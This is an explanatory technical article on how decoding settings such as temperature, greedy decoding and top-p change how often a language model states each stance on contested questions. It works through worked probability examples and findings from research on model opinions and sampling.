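# How greedy and low-temperature decoding turn mixed internal opinions into uniform stated stances

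## Background: answer probabilities, decoding settings and a model's opinion

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. A further step, called decoding, turns these probabilities into words, using a rule chosen by whoever runs the system. The rule makes little difference when one continuation has nearly all the probability. It can matter more on contested questions, where a model may divide its probability between several stances. A stance is the position a written answer takes, whatever its wording.

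Suppose a model is asked "Should 16-year-olds have the vote?" and told to answer in one word, and it gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. These probabilities are the model's answer distribution for that prompt, and a modest majority like this is a lean. Now suppose a hundred people ask the question, each in a new conversation. Neutral sampling picks each answer with the probability the model gives it, so about sixty people see "yes" and forty see "no", give or take five. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so all hundred see "yes", even though the trained model is the same. A user who sees a single "yes" can't tell which decoding method produced it, or whether the split was 60–40 or 99–1.

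Greedy decoding is the limiting case of sharpening, which means any change that moves probability from the less likely options to the likeliest one.

### From scores to words

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, put the usual size of that vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the network gives every token in it a score, or logit. Scores can be any numbers, negative ones included, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

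p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own distribution. The 60–40 split in the voting example requires a score for "yes" only 0.405 higher than the score for "no", because exp(0.405) is about 1.5 and odds of 1.5 to 1 are 60–40. A 99–1 split requires a gap of about 4.6. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so only the gaps between scores matter.

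A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the options, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four options whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top option gets 64% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 45% at T = 2. Temperature changes the size of the favourite's lead but not the ranking, so no temperature can make "no" the favourite in the voting example.

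The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so systems that offer this setting usually treat it as a request for greedy or near-greedy decoding, Hydari and Iqbal explain. They add that as T approaches zero, two options with exactly equal scores keep half the probability each, but a greedy decoder has to pick one, typically whichever comes first in the vocabulary. A model split exactly 50–50 would then give the same answer every time because of vocabulary order, which has nothing to do with the question.

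After the softmax gives each token a probability, the decoder selects one. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, with each piece's length equal to its token's probability. The piece the dart hits determines the next token. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. Greedy decoding takes the longest piece instead. The decoder then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure, so an answer of several paragraphs involves hundreds of draws, and the stance may depend on any of them.

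Sampling from the full distribution can produce incoherent text, because tens of thousands of tokens have tiny probabilities that together become noticeable. Aboulalaâ calculates that if this tail holds 3% of the probability, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one implausible token, and everything after it builds on the mistake. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this "unreliable tail" for the incoherent text that plain sampling produced from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They also found that searching for the most probable text led to bland, repetitive prose, so always taking the most likely option did not solve the problem.

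The usual remedy is to cut the tail off and rescale what remains so that it adds up to 1 again. Three rules for where to cut are common, and Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, set them side by side:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
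- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed it and recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

At ordinary settings, none of these changes a 60–40 split. Top-p at 0.9 keeps both answers because "yes" alone doesn't reach 90%, and min-p at 0.1 removes only answers below 6%. If the split is 95–5, however, both rules remove the 5% answer, and the model says "yes" every time even though the temperature is still 1. Top-p at 0.5 would do the same to the 60–40 split, because "yes" alone meets the threshold. Neutral sampling therefore requires both a temperature of 1 and no answers cut off.

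### What "opinion" means here

For the prompt in the example, the model assigns 60% of its probability to answers that take the "yes" stance on votes at 16. This does not establish that the model is 60% in favour of votes at 16 in general, because an "internal opinion" in this sense is a property of a model and a prompt together.

Whether it is also a belief is an open question in philosophy. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the practice of attributing credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions, to models. Their main difficulty is that a model's probabilities attach to tokens, while a credence attaches to a proposition. The simplest method equates the credence with the probability of the token "Yes", but "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition, so their probabilities must be added. Some probability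 also goes to tokens that don't answer the question (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so one might divide by the total for all the yes and no tokens. That excludes "perhaps" and "unsure", which are also legitimate attitudes to a proposition. Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also change the probabilities, and there is no principled reason to prefer one wording. Keeling and Street conclude that model credences plausibly exist, that the evidence is inconclusive, and that current techniques may fail to measure them even if they do exist.

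They also argue that temperature is a distorting factor, because a model's credences, if it has any, lie in its trained parameters, while the user sets the temperature. To avoid this distortion, they suggest neutral sampling, with a temperature of 1 and top-p with p = 1. Aboulalaâ reaches the same rule from probability theory, arguing that it is the only one that reproduces the trained distribution exactly and is therefore the right one for studying the model itself.

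In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set aside the metaphysics of belief and test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its responses. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, working out hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case had 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number per case from a model's responses to some of the prompts, then used it to predict the model's responses to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the true responses correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.

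This is decent evidence that strong models behave as if they held degrees of belief about facts, but it applies only partly to contested questions. A patient either has kidney disease or does not, so 60% can be an estimate of how likely the disease is. There is no comparable fact to estimate about votes at 16, and the 60% there may reflect a value judgement, a guess about what people usually write, or a habit of agreeing.

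A model's answer distribution is related to the mix of stances in its training data, but the proportions need not match. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of the text used to train three families of open models and compared the stances in it with those of the models. Across eight policy issues the correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most of the base models, before post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences). So the models tend to lean further one way on the issues where the documents do. This correlation does not show that a 60–40 split in the documents produces a 60–40 split in the answers. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents were politically engaged, and a model generalises from similar contexts instead of looking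 up and counting the relevant documents, which is how it can answer a question that no document contains.

### Reading the distribution

Researchers have three main ways of getting at a model's answer distribution.

The first method is log-probability readout. The researcher labels the options A, B and so on, and reads the probabilities the model gives those letters as the next token, without generating an answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) call this the canonical method in opinion research on models in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. It requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers.

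Repeated sampling involves asking the same question many times and counting the answers, so it needs only the written answers. Sample sizes differ widely. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version with five answers at a temperature of 0.7. Ceron and colleagues took 30 answers at a temperature of 1 for each of 72 versions of a statement, 2,160 in all. Small samples are noisy. Under neutral sampling, five draws from a 60–40 split all agree about 9% of the time.

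The remaining method is to ask the model to write out the proportion for each answer option, which gives a verbalized distribution. For the question "How much do you trust vaccines?", with four options from "a lot" to "not at all", the reply might be 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. Meister and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which the model writes 30 answer letters in one reply, as though it were 30 respondents.

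Decoding settings affect these methods differently. They do not affect log-probabilities read at temperature 1. They fully affect repeated sampling, so under greedy decoding a hundred repetitions return the same answer. A verbalized distribution is also decoded text, but a model can still state a 60/40 split under greedy decoding. The stated percentages may also describe something other than the model's own tendency to answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) labels the log-probabilities "behavior", because they determine which option a greedy decoder outputs, and the percentages "knowledge", because they express what the model has learned about some group's opinions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for travel choices, between the one destination a model would pick and the distribution of probabilities it states.

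### What a range of views would look like

If uniform answers are a problem, there is more than one possible alternative. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses those terms to categorize the field.

A single response is Overton-pluralistic if it sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They call the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, adapting a term from political science. Someone has to decide which answers belong in the window, and choosing badly produces false balance.

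A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a requested perspective, such as that of a philosophical school or a national culture. Deciding which perspectives to allow is hard.

A model shows distributional pluralism with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each answer as members of that population are. Such a model is useful for simulating surveys, but it also expresses common harmful views as often as people in that population do. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is also unclear which population the model should match.

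Greedy decoding affects these three kinds of pluralism very differently. It loses distributional pluralism because it always picks the same option for a fixed prompt, which can match only a unanimous population. Overton pluralism can survive, because a greedy decoder may write the same balanced survey of arguments for every user. Steerable pluralism can also survive, because a request for a different perspective is a different prompt with its own answer distribution. Neutral sampling guarantees none of the three. If the model's answer probabilities split 60–40 and the public splits 30–70, the sampled answers will vary but still misrepresent public opinion.

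### Uniform and extreme

A model's answers are uniform if they are always the same, and extreme if they lie far from the middle of the range of views. The scores that researchers report can blur this distinction. Ceron and colleagues code responses from −1 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement, average them, and treat a value near −1 or 1 as a sign of consistency. On this scale, the voting example scores 0.2 under neutral sampling (0.6 minus 0.4) and 1 under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding raises the score by removing the "no" answers that offset the "yes" answers. Each "yes" is exactly as strong as before, so the increase is not radicalisation, although it looks like it.

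With graded options, greedy decoding makes a model's answers uniform, but whether it also makes them extreme depends on where the most likely option falls on the scale. If a model spreads its probability over "strongly oppose" (10%), "oppose" (20%), "neither" (35%), "support" (20%) and "strongly support" (15%), neutral sampling puts a quarter of the answers at the two ends of the scale. Greedy decoding always returns "neither", so the answers become uniform and less extreme. If the probabilities are instead 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, in the same order, the average answer under neutral sampling lies midway between "neither" and "support", but greedy decoding always returns "strongly support".

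## Theory: how temperature changes the odds of a single choice

If a model gives "yes" a 60% probability and "no" 40%, greedy decoding produces "yes" every time, while sampling at temperature 1 produces it 60% of the time. Temperatures between 0 and 1 produce "yes" at a rate between 60% and 100%, which the softmax formula determines.

### Odds raised to a power

Divide the probability of "yes" at temperature T by the probability of "no". The two share a denominator, which cancels and leaves exp((z_yes − z_no) / T). At T = 1 this is exp(z_yes − z_no), the odds in the model's own answer distribution. Dividing an exponent by T has the same effect as raising the whole expression to the power 1/T, so:

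odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

A 60–40 lean toward "yes" has odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, the odds become 2.25 to 1, and "yes" gets 69%. At T = 0.2 the power is 5, the odds become 7.6 to 1, and "yes" gets 88%.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the effect of changing the temperature can be calculated from the model's probabilities alone. Anyone who has the answer distribution at temperature 1 can therefore work out the distribution at any other temperature, even if the provider keeps the raw scores private. Mattei and Loureiro trace the rule to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used the exponent to test whether a set of forecasts was too cautious or too bold.

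The table applies the formula to four leans. Its last column gives the temperature at which the majority answer reaches 95%.

| Majority share at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 | Greedy | T needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 73% | 88% | 100% | 0.07 |
| 60% | 64% | 69% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 0.14 |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% | 0.75 |

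Lowering the temperature affects a modest preference most when the temperature is already low, because the odds are raised to the power 1/T. Going from T = 1 to T = 0.7 increases the power from 1 to about 1.4, but going from T = 0.2 to T = 0.1 increases it from 5 to 10.

In 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described a temperature of 0.7 as the default recommended for many models. This setting changes a 60–40 lean only slightly. Among a hundred users, about four who would have seen "no" at temperature 1 now see "yes", which is less than the chance variation between groups of that size. A researcher would need more than a thousand answers at each temperature for the gap to reach two standard errors.

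The temperature that produces a given majority is the logarithm of the original odds divided by the logarithm of the target odds. Turning 60–40 into 95–5 takes a temperature of 0.405 / 2.944, or about 0.14. Few general recommendations go that low, but Willison noticed that Mistral came close by advising 0.15 for Mistral Small 3.2. At that temperature, a 60–40 lean becomes 94–6. For the later Mistral Small 4, vLLM's setup guide *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* recommends 0.0 to 0.7, depending on the task, when the model answers without reasoning first. Across that range, the 60% majority grows to between 64% and 100%.

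With more than two options, the formula holds for every pair. Mattei and Loureiro give an example in which lowering the temperature to about 0.25 turns a 40–35–25 split into roughly 57–34–9. The odds between the top two options rise only from 1.1 to 1.7, so the runner-up keeps almost all of its share, and the favourite gains mainly at the expense of the third option.

They also prove that, for a single choice, lowering the temperature always concentrates the distribution, on almost any reasonable measure of spread. It is also the least distorting way to do this, in the sense that, of all the distributions with a given entropy (a standard measure of spread), the tempered one is closest to the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are.

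The guarantee does not extend to answers pooled across different prompts. Suppose half of all users word the voting question so that the model gives "yes" a 95% probability, and the other half word it so that "yes" gets 45%. Under neutral sampling, 70% of all answers are "yes". Under greedy decoding, the first group always sees "yes" and the second always sees "no", so the pooled answers split 50–50, which is more even than under neutral sampling.

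The formula also does not apply to whole texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature token by token does not raise the probability of a complete text to a power. The numbers here therefore describe one choice between fixed options, such as a one-word answer, and assume each stance has a single wording.

### Twenty small leans

Questionnaires add up many answers, so slightly sharpening the odds on each one can change the total a lot, even though a 60–40 lean on a single question is hardly a political profile.

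Suppose a questionnaire has twenty questions, each with one left-wing and one right-wing answer, and a model gives the left-wing answer a 60% probability on each one. A researcher asks each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

| Setting | Average left-wing answers out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are left-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sampling | 12.0 | 0.004% |
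| T = 0.7 | 12.8 | 0.01% |
| T = 0.5 | 13.8 | 0.06% |
| T = 0.2 | 17.7 | 8% |
| T = 0.1 | 19.7 | 71% |
| Greedy | 20 | 100% |

Under neutral sampling, the model looks mildly left of centre and would score 18 or more about once in 280 attempts. At T = 0.2, a score of 18 is typical. Under greedy decoding, the model looks doctrinaire because it gives the left-wing answer to every item. A different model with an 88% chance of giving the left-wing answer to each item would produce the same distribution of scores under neutral sampling as this one does at T = 0.2, so nobody could tell the two models apart from their scores alone.

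Twenty leans of 51% and twenty leans of 99% both give a greedy score of 20 out of 20.

The doctrinaire result occurs only if the model leans the same way on every item. If it leans 60% left on twelve items and 60% right on the other eight, greedy decoding gives 12 left-wing answers, and neutral sampling gives 10.4 on average. The model that leans 60% left on all twenty items also averages 12 under neutral sampling, although its views are quite different. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used.

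### Four-point scales

On graded scales, uniform answers need not be extreme ones, and temperatures between 0 and 1 can have effects of their own. Compare two models answering the same item:

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, neutral sampling | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model A, T = 0.2 | 0.1% | 2% | 79% | 19% |
| Model A, greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
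| Model B, neutral sampling | 30% | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Model B, T = 0.2 | 30% | 4% | 1% | 65% |
| Model B, greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Model A's answers become more moderate as the temperature falls, with the share at the two ends of the scale dropping from 40% to 19% and then to zero.

Model B, by contrast, gives exactly half its answers on each side of the scale under neutral sampling, but greedy decoding makes it answer "strongly agree" every time. This happens because greedy decoding picks the single most likely option and never adds up the two kinds of disagreement. If another five percentage points moved from "agree" to "disagree", model B would disagree 55% of the time under neutral sampling and still always answer "strongly agree" under greedy decoding.

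In the middle row for model B, at T = 0.2, the two moderate options have almost no probability left, but "strongly disagree" still has 30% because it started close behind the favourite. A researcher would report that the model is polarised if they sampled at this temperature, but committed to one stance if they used greedy decoding.

### Top-p as a hard cut

At any temperature above zero, every option keeps some probability. Top-p can remove an option altogether.

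Top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.9 removes the minority view in a 92–8 split, whereas lowering the temperature to 0.7 with no cut-off would leave that view about 3%. The same cut-off leaves a 60–40 split unchanged. Because the cut-off is abrupt, at temperature 1 a view with 11% of the probability appears in about 11 of every 100 answers, while a view with 10% never appears.

With several options, the remaining ones share the discarded probability in proportion to their size. Dropping the 8% option from a 52–40–8 split gives 57–43, so the larger minority option gains slightly.

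Many systems use temperature and top-p together. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, suggests a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for its Qwen3 models when they answer without a reasoning stage. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, and notes that the order matters. With Qwen's settings in that order, temperature first turns a 75–25 split between two answers into 83–17. The majority answer now exceeds the 80% threshold, so top-p removes the minority answer and the model always gives the majority one. If top-p came first, both answers would remain, because 75% is below the threshold, and the final split would be 83–17.

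With these two settings in the conventional order, any two-way lean of about 73% or more becomes completely uniform, while a 60–40 lean becomes only 64–36. A temperature of 0.7 therefore has a mild effect on small leans, but adding a tight top-p can make the effect on larger leans severe.

### When the likeliest answer is the right one to give

There is a good argument for greedy decoding when a question has one correct answer. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a patient has kidney disease, and that such estimates are accurate on average. If the decoder answers "disease" with probability q, its chance of being right is:

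0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The chance of a correct diagnosis rises steadily with q, so q = 1 is best. Greedy decoding, which sets q = 1, is right 60% of the time. Neutral sampling is right only 52% of the time, because it often gives the less likely diagnosis for no medical reason.

Psychologists call the two policies maximising and probability matching. The study *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* illustrates them with two buttons that pay out on 70% and 30% of trials. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who presses it on 70% of trials wins 58% of the time.

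*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives greedy decoding from a more general problem, in which the decoder chooses a probability distribution over tokens before it picks one. If the aim is only to maximise the average score, the best distribution puts all the probability on the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. If the aim also includes a bonus for entropy, with weight T, the best distribution is the softmax at temperature T.

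In the voting example, let "yes" score 0.405 and "no" score 0. Always answering "yes" gives an average score of 0.405 and zero entropy, for a total of 0.405. Answering "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time lowers the average score to 0.243, but at T = 1 the entropy adds 0.673, for a total of 0.916. Temperature can thus be read as the weight on entropy in the decoder's objective, and greedy decoding is optimal when that weight is zero.

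Even for questions with a correct answer, the argument assumes that all errors are equally bad. This is often false on a graded scale, where 6 is a better guess than 1 if the truth is 7. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using models that judge the quality of other models' responses, mostly by scoring them from 1 to 9. They compared the most likely judgement, which greedy decoding returns, with the average of all possible judgements, weighted by probability. The average agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons.

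This is partly because the most likely score hides slight preferences. In one test, GPT-4o scored each response separately, and its most likely scores tied for 17% of the pairs. On those pairs, the average of its score distribution was 72% accurate at identifying the better response, so greedy decoding discarded useful information.

The argument also applies to only one choice at a time. In a long chain of reasoning, picking the most likely token at each step may not lead to the conclusion most likely to be correct. Qwen's documentation warns against greedy decoding in Qwen3's reasoning mode because it can cause worse performance and endless repetition.

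The argument fails more completely when the aim is to represent a spread of views. If 60% of a population supports votes at 16 and 40% opposes them, there is no single correct answer for a simulated member of that population, so accuracy depends on the proportion of each answer over many draws. A decoder that outputs "yes" with probability q misses the true proportion by |q − 0.6|, which is zero at q = 0.6 and 40 percentage points at q = 1. Always choosing the most likely answer, the best policy for diagnosis, is therefore worse here than tossing a coin, which misses by 10 points. Aboulalaâ makes the same point about text in general. If a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, always writing it over-represents it.

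This assumes that the model's distribution matches the population's. If the model gives "in favour" a 60% probability but 90% of the population is in favour, greedy decoding happens to come closer than neutral sampling, missing by 10 points instead of 30.

The case for greedy decoding is stronger for an individual user. Someone who asks once sees one answer under either method, so neutral sampling doesn't show them a range of views. It picks "yes" or "no" at random, and may give the opposite answer to the same question tomorrow. Consistent answers are useful to a teacher who marks essays with a model and wants identical essays to get identical marks, and to anyone who wants one stable recommendation to argue with. The drawback appears only across users, who all get the same answer to a question on which the model was nearly undecided.

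That stability also holds only for a fixed prompt. If a slight rewording shifts the model's odds from 51–49 to 49–51, greedy decoding changes every answer, while neutral sampling changes two in a hundred.

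## Theory: why a whole written answer can behave differently

The odds formula does not determine how often each stance appears in answers longer than one word, because a written answer usually takes many tokens and a model can express the same stance in many ways. Temperature acts on each token separately, but a stance is a property of the whole text, so lowering the temperature sometimes makes the majority stance less common. Greedy decoding can even return the minority stance every time.

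### Several wordings for one stance

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "No" 40% of the time, "Yes" 35% of the time and "Certainly" 25% of the time. "Yes" and "Certainly" both express agreement, so 60% of the answers agree under neutral sampling. But the softmax treats them as separate options, so the most likely single option is "No".

| Setting | "No" | "Yes" | "Certainly" | Agreement in total |
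|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sampling | 40% | 35% | 25% | 60% |
| T = 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 54% |
| T = 0.2 | 62% | 32% | 6% | 38% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model agrees less than half the time once the temperature drops below about 0.38. If the prompt had allowed only "yes" or "no", and the 25% for "Certainly" had gone to "Yes", the same model would have agreed 88% of the time at T = 0.2 and every time under greedy decoding. The format instruction would therefore have reversed the greedy answer without changing how often the model agrees under neutral sampling.

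When one stance has k equally likely wordings and its rival has only one, the odds of the first stance at temperature T are its original odds raised to the power 1/T, as before, then divided by k^(1/T − 1). At T = 1 the divisor is 1, so the number of wordings makes no difference. At T = 0.2 with two wordings, the divisor is 16. Original odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour would become 7.6 to 1 without the divisor, but with it they become about 2 to 1 against. If both stances have the same number of equally likely wordings, the divisors cancel and the single-choice formula holds again. The distortion therefore comes from one stance having more wordings than the other. A qualified "yes, but only in local elections" probably has more than a flat "no".

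*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of competition between strings that mean the same thing. The paper studied multiple-choice tests in which the researcher picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A." The paper's correction divides each option's probability by how likely that wording is in such a context regardless of the question. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33% to 58%, though it lowered accuracy on some other tests.

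Holtzman and colleagues thought the problem was smaller when a model writes freely, because the answer is likely to be valid as long as most of the probability goes to valid strings. This is true of neutral sampling but not of greedy decoding. In the example, 60% of the probability goes to agreement, yet greedy decoding never produces "Yes" or "Certainly".

A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), gives a test for when the competition can be ignored. If the strings outside the list of options together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, they cannot change which option wins. The example fails this test when "Yes" and "No" are the listed options, because the gap between them is 5 points and "Certainly" has 25. A questionnaire that gets a model to reply with a single letter should usually pass, since it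 leaves almost no probability for anything else, but a chatbot's ordinary prose doesn't restrict the alternatives in this way.

### Openings that lead to different conclusions

Longer answers bring a second complication, because the early tokens change the probabilities of the later ones. Suppose an answer about votes at 16 can start in two ways. Opening A, with a probability of 55%, is about fairness to young people, and 55% of the answers that start this way end in agreement. Opening B, with a probability of 45%, is about maturity, and only 10% of those answers end in agreement. Under neutral sampling the model agrees 35% of the time:

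0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.3475

Greedy decoding chooses opening A over opening B, 55% to 45%, and then chooses agreement over disagreement by the same margin. It therefore agrees every time, although the model would disagree in nearly two-thirds of answers sampled from its own probabilities. The greedy path has a probability of only 30%, while the path through opening B to disagreement has 40.5%. Greedy decoding misses this more likely path because it chooses the opening without taking into account that disagreement is nearly certain after opening B.

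Agreement does not rise steadily as the temperature falls. It is 34% at T = 0.7 and 36% at T = 0.5, close to where it started. At T = 0.2 the decoder picks opening A 73% of the time and then agrees 73% of the time, so overall agreement is about 54%. The majority switches to agreement at roughly T = 0.23. Someone who compared only T = 1.0 with T = 0.7 would conclude that temperature had no effect on this question.

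These numbers were chosen to produce a reversal, and many trees don't produce one. If opening A also led to disagreement more often than not, greedy decoding would return disagreement, the majority stance, as it does for a single choice. How often real answers resemble the tree in this example has to be measured.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Another way to favour likely answers is to raise the probability of each complete text to a power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Researchers call this a power distribution and are interested in it mainly because it improves models' reasoning without further training. It differs from low-temperature sampling, and *Reasoning with Sampling* traces the difference to how each method treats possible continuations. At a given step, a low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the texts that could follow a token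 and raises the total to a power. The power distribution raises each text's probability to the power before adding them up, so it favours a token with one very likely continuation over a token with many middling ones.

In the two-step tree, the four complete texts have these probabilities:

- A, then agreement: 30.25%
- A, then disagreement: 24.75%
- B, then agreement: 4.5%
- B, then disagreement: 40.5%

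Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fifth power and rescaling them lowers the probability of agreement from 35% to about 18%, whereas sampling at a temperature of 0.2, which applies the same power at each token, raises it to 54%.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to normalisation, the rescaling that makes probabilities add up to 1. Temperature sampling rescales at every token, while the power distribution rescales only once, over complete texts. In the tree, the two conclusions after opening A are at 55% and 45%. Their fifth powers add up to only 0.069, so the decoder divides by 0.069 to make them add up to 1. After opening B the conclusions are at 90% and 10%, and the divisor is 0.59. Dividing by the smaller number raises every text through A by a factor of about 8.6 relative to the texts through B. In effect, token-by-token sharpening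 cancels the penalty that the power distribution gives a text for passing through an uncertain step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) turns this argument into a short proof that the two methods agree only if the product of these divisors is the same for every possible text.

Low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can differ almost completely. In *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, a follow-up to the earlier paper, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu give an example with two-token texts that start with either a or b. Only one token can follow a, while N equally likely tokens can follow b. If a has a probability of 25%, b has 75% and N = 100, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of starting with a to 10%, because it squares the two first-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The power distribution with power 2 instead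 squares the probabilities of whole texts. This raises the probability of starting with a to 92%, because the one text that starts with a has a probability of 25% and each text that starts with b has only 0.75%. For any power above 1, making b likelier and adding more continuations after it can bring the two distributions as close to complete disagreement as desired.

Tuning the temperature at each step would not help either. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a case where two openings are equally likely but differ in what follows. Any per-step temperature keeps the openings equally likely, while applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole texts splits them 58–42.

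The difference affects results in practice, at least in mathematics. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the MATH500 benchmark. It solved 50% of the problems with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, 63% at temperature 0.25, and 71.5% with their method for sampling from the matching power distribution. Both kinds of sharpening helped, but they evidently led to different answers on many problems. The result doesn't show which would better represent a model's stances.

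Neither sharpening tokens nor sharpening whole texts is designed to enlarge the majority stance. In the "No", "Yes", "Certainly" example, every answer is treated as one token, so the two methods give the same result, and both favour "No". To enlarge the majority stance reliably, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that share a stance and sharpen the totals. This table applies each method to both examples, first with a power of 5 (T = 0.2) and then as the power grows without limit.

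| What is sharpened | Wording example: agreement at power 5 | In the limit | Two-step tree: agreement at power 5 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral sampling) | 60% | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Each token | 38% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Each complete text | 38% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| The stance | 88% | 100% | 4% | 0% |

Only the last row matches the odds formula, and ordinary temperature settings belong to the second row. A decoder that worked on stances would need a way to detect when two texts mean the same thing, which methods that sample by meaning try to do.

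### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before they give an answer. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, describe what this does to the answer distribution. If z is a reasoning text and a is an answer, the probability of the answer to a prompt x is a sum over every reasoning text the model might have written:

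m(a | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability of the reasoning and π(a | x, z) is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. The probability of a stance is therefore an average over reasoning paths, but each response follows only one path.

Suppose 60% of a model's sampled reasoning texts support letting 16-year-olds vote, and the model then answers "yes" with 99% probability. The other 40% oppose it, and the probability of "yes" is then 1%. The model answers "yes" about 60% of the time overall, but the probability of "yes" at the final token is always either 99% or 1%. Lowering the temperature for that token alone would change almost nothing, because the reasoning has already nearly determined the answer, but lowering it during the reasoning could change a lot by affecting how often the model reaches each conclusion.

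Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found cases of this in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They took one response to a question and, at each token, swapped in every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, then let the model finish the text 30 times from there. They used these completions to estimate the distribution of final answers at every point in the response.

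One of their questions was about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first part of a greedily decoded response, the most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the decoder wrote the name Mia Sara in its first reasoning step, and nearly all the probability moved to that wrong answer. The model's confidence was about 40% at the first token of the response and close to 100% at the last. Greedy decoding had followed a locally favoured token away from the answer the model was most likely to reach, much as it does in the two-step tree.

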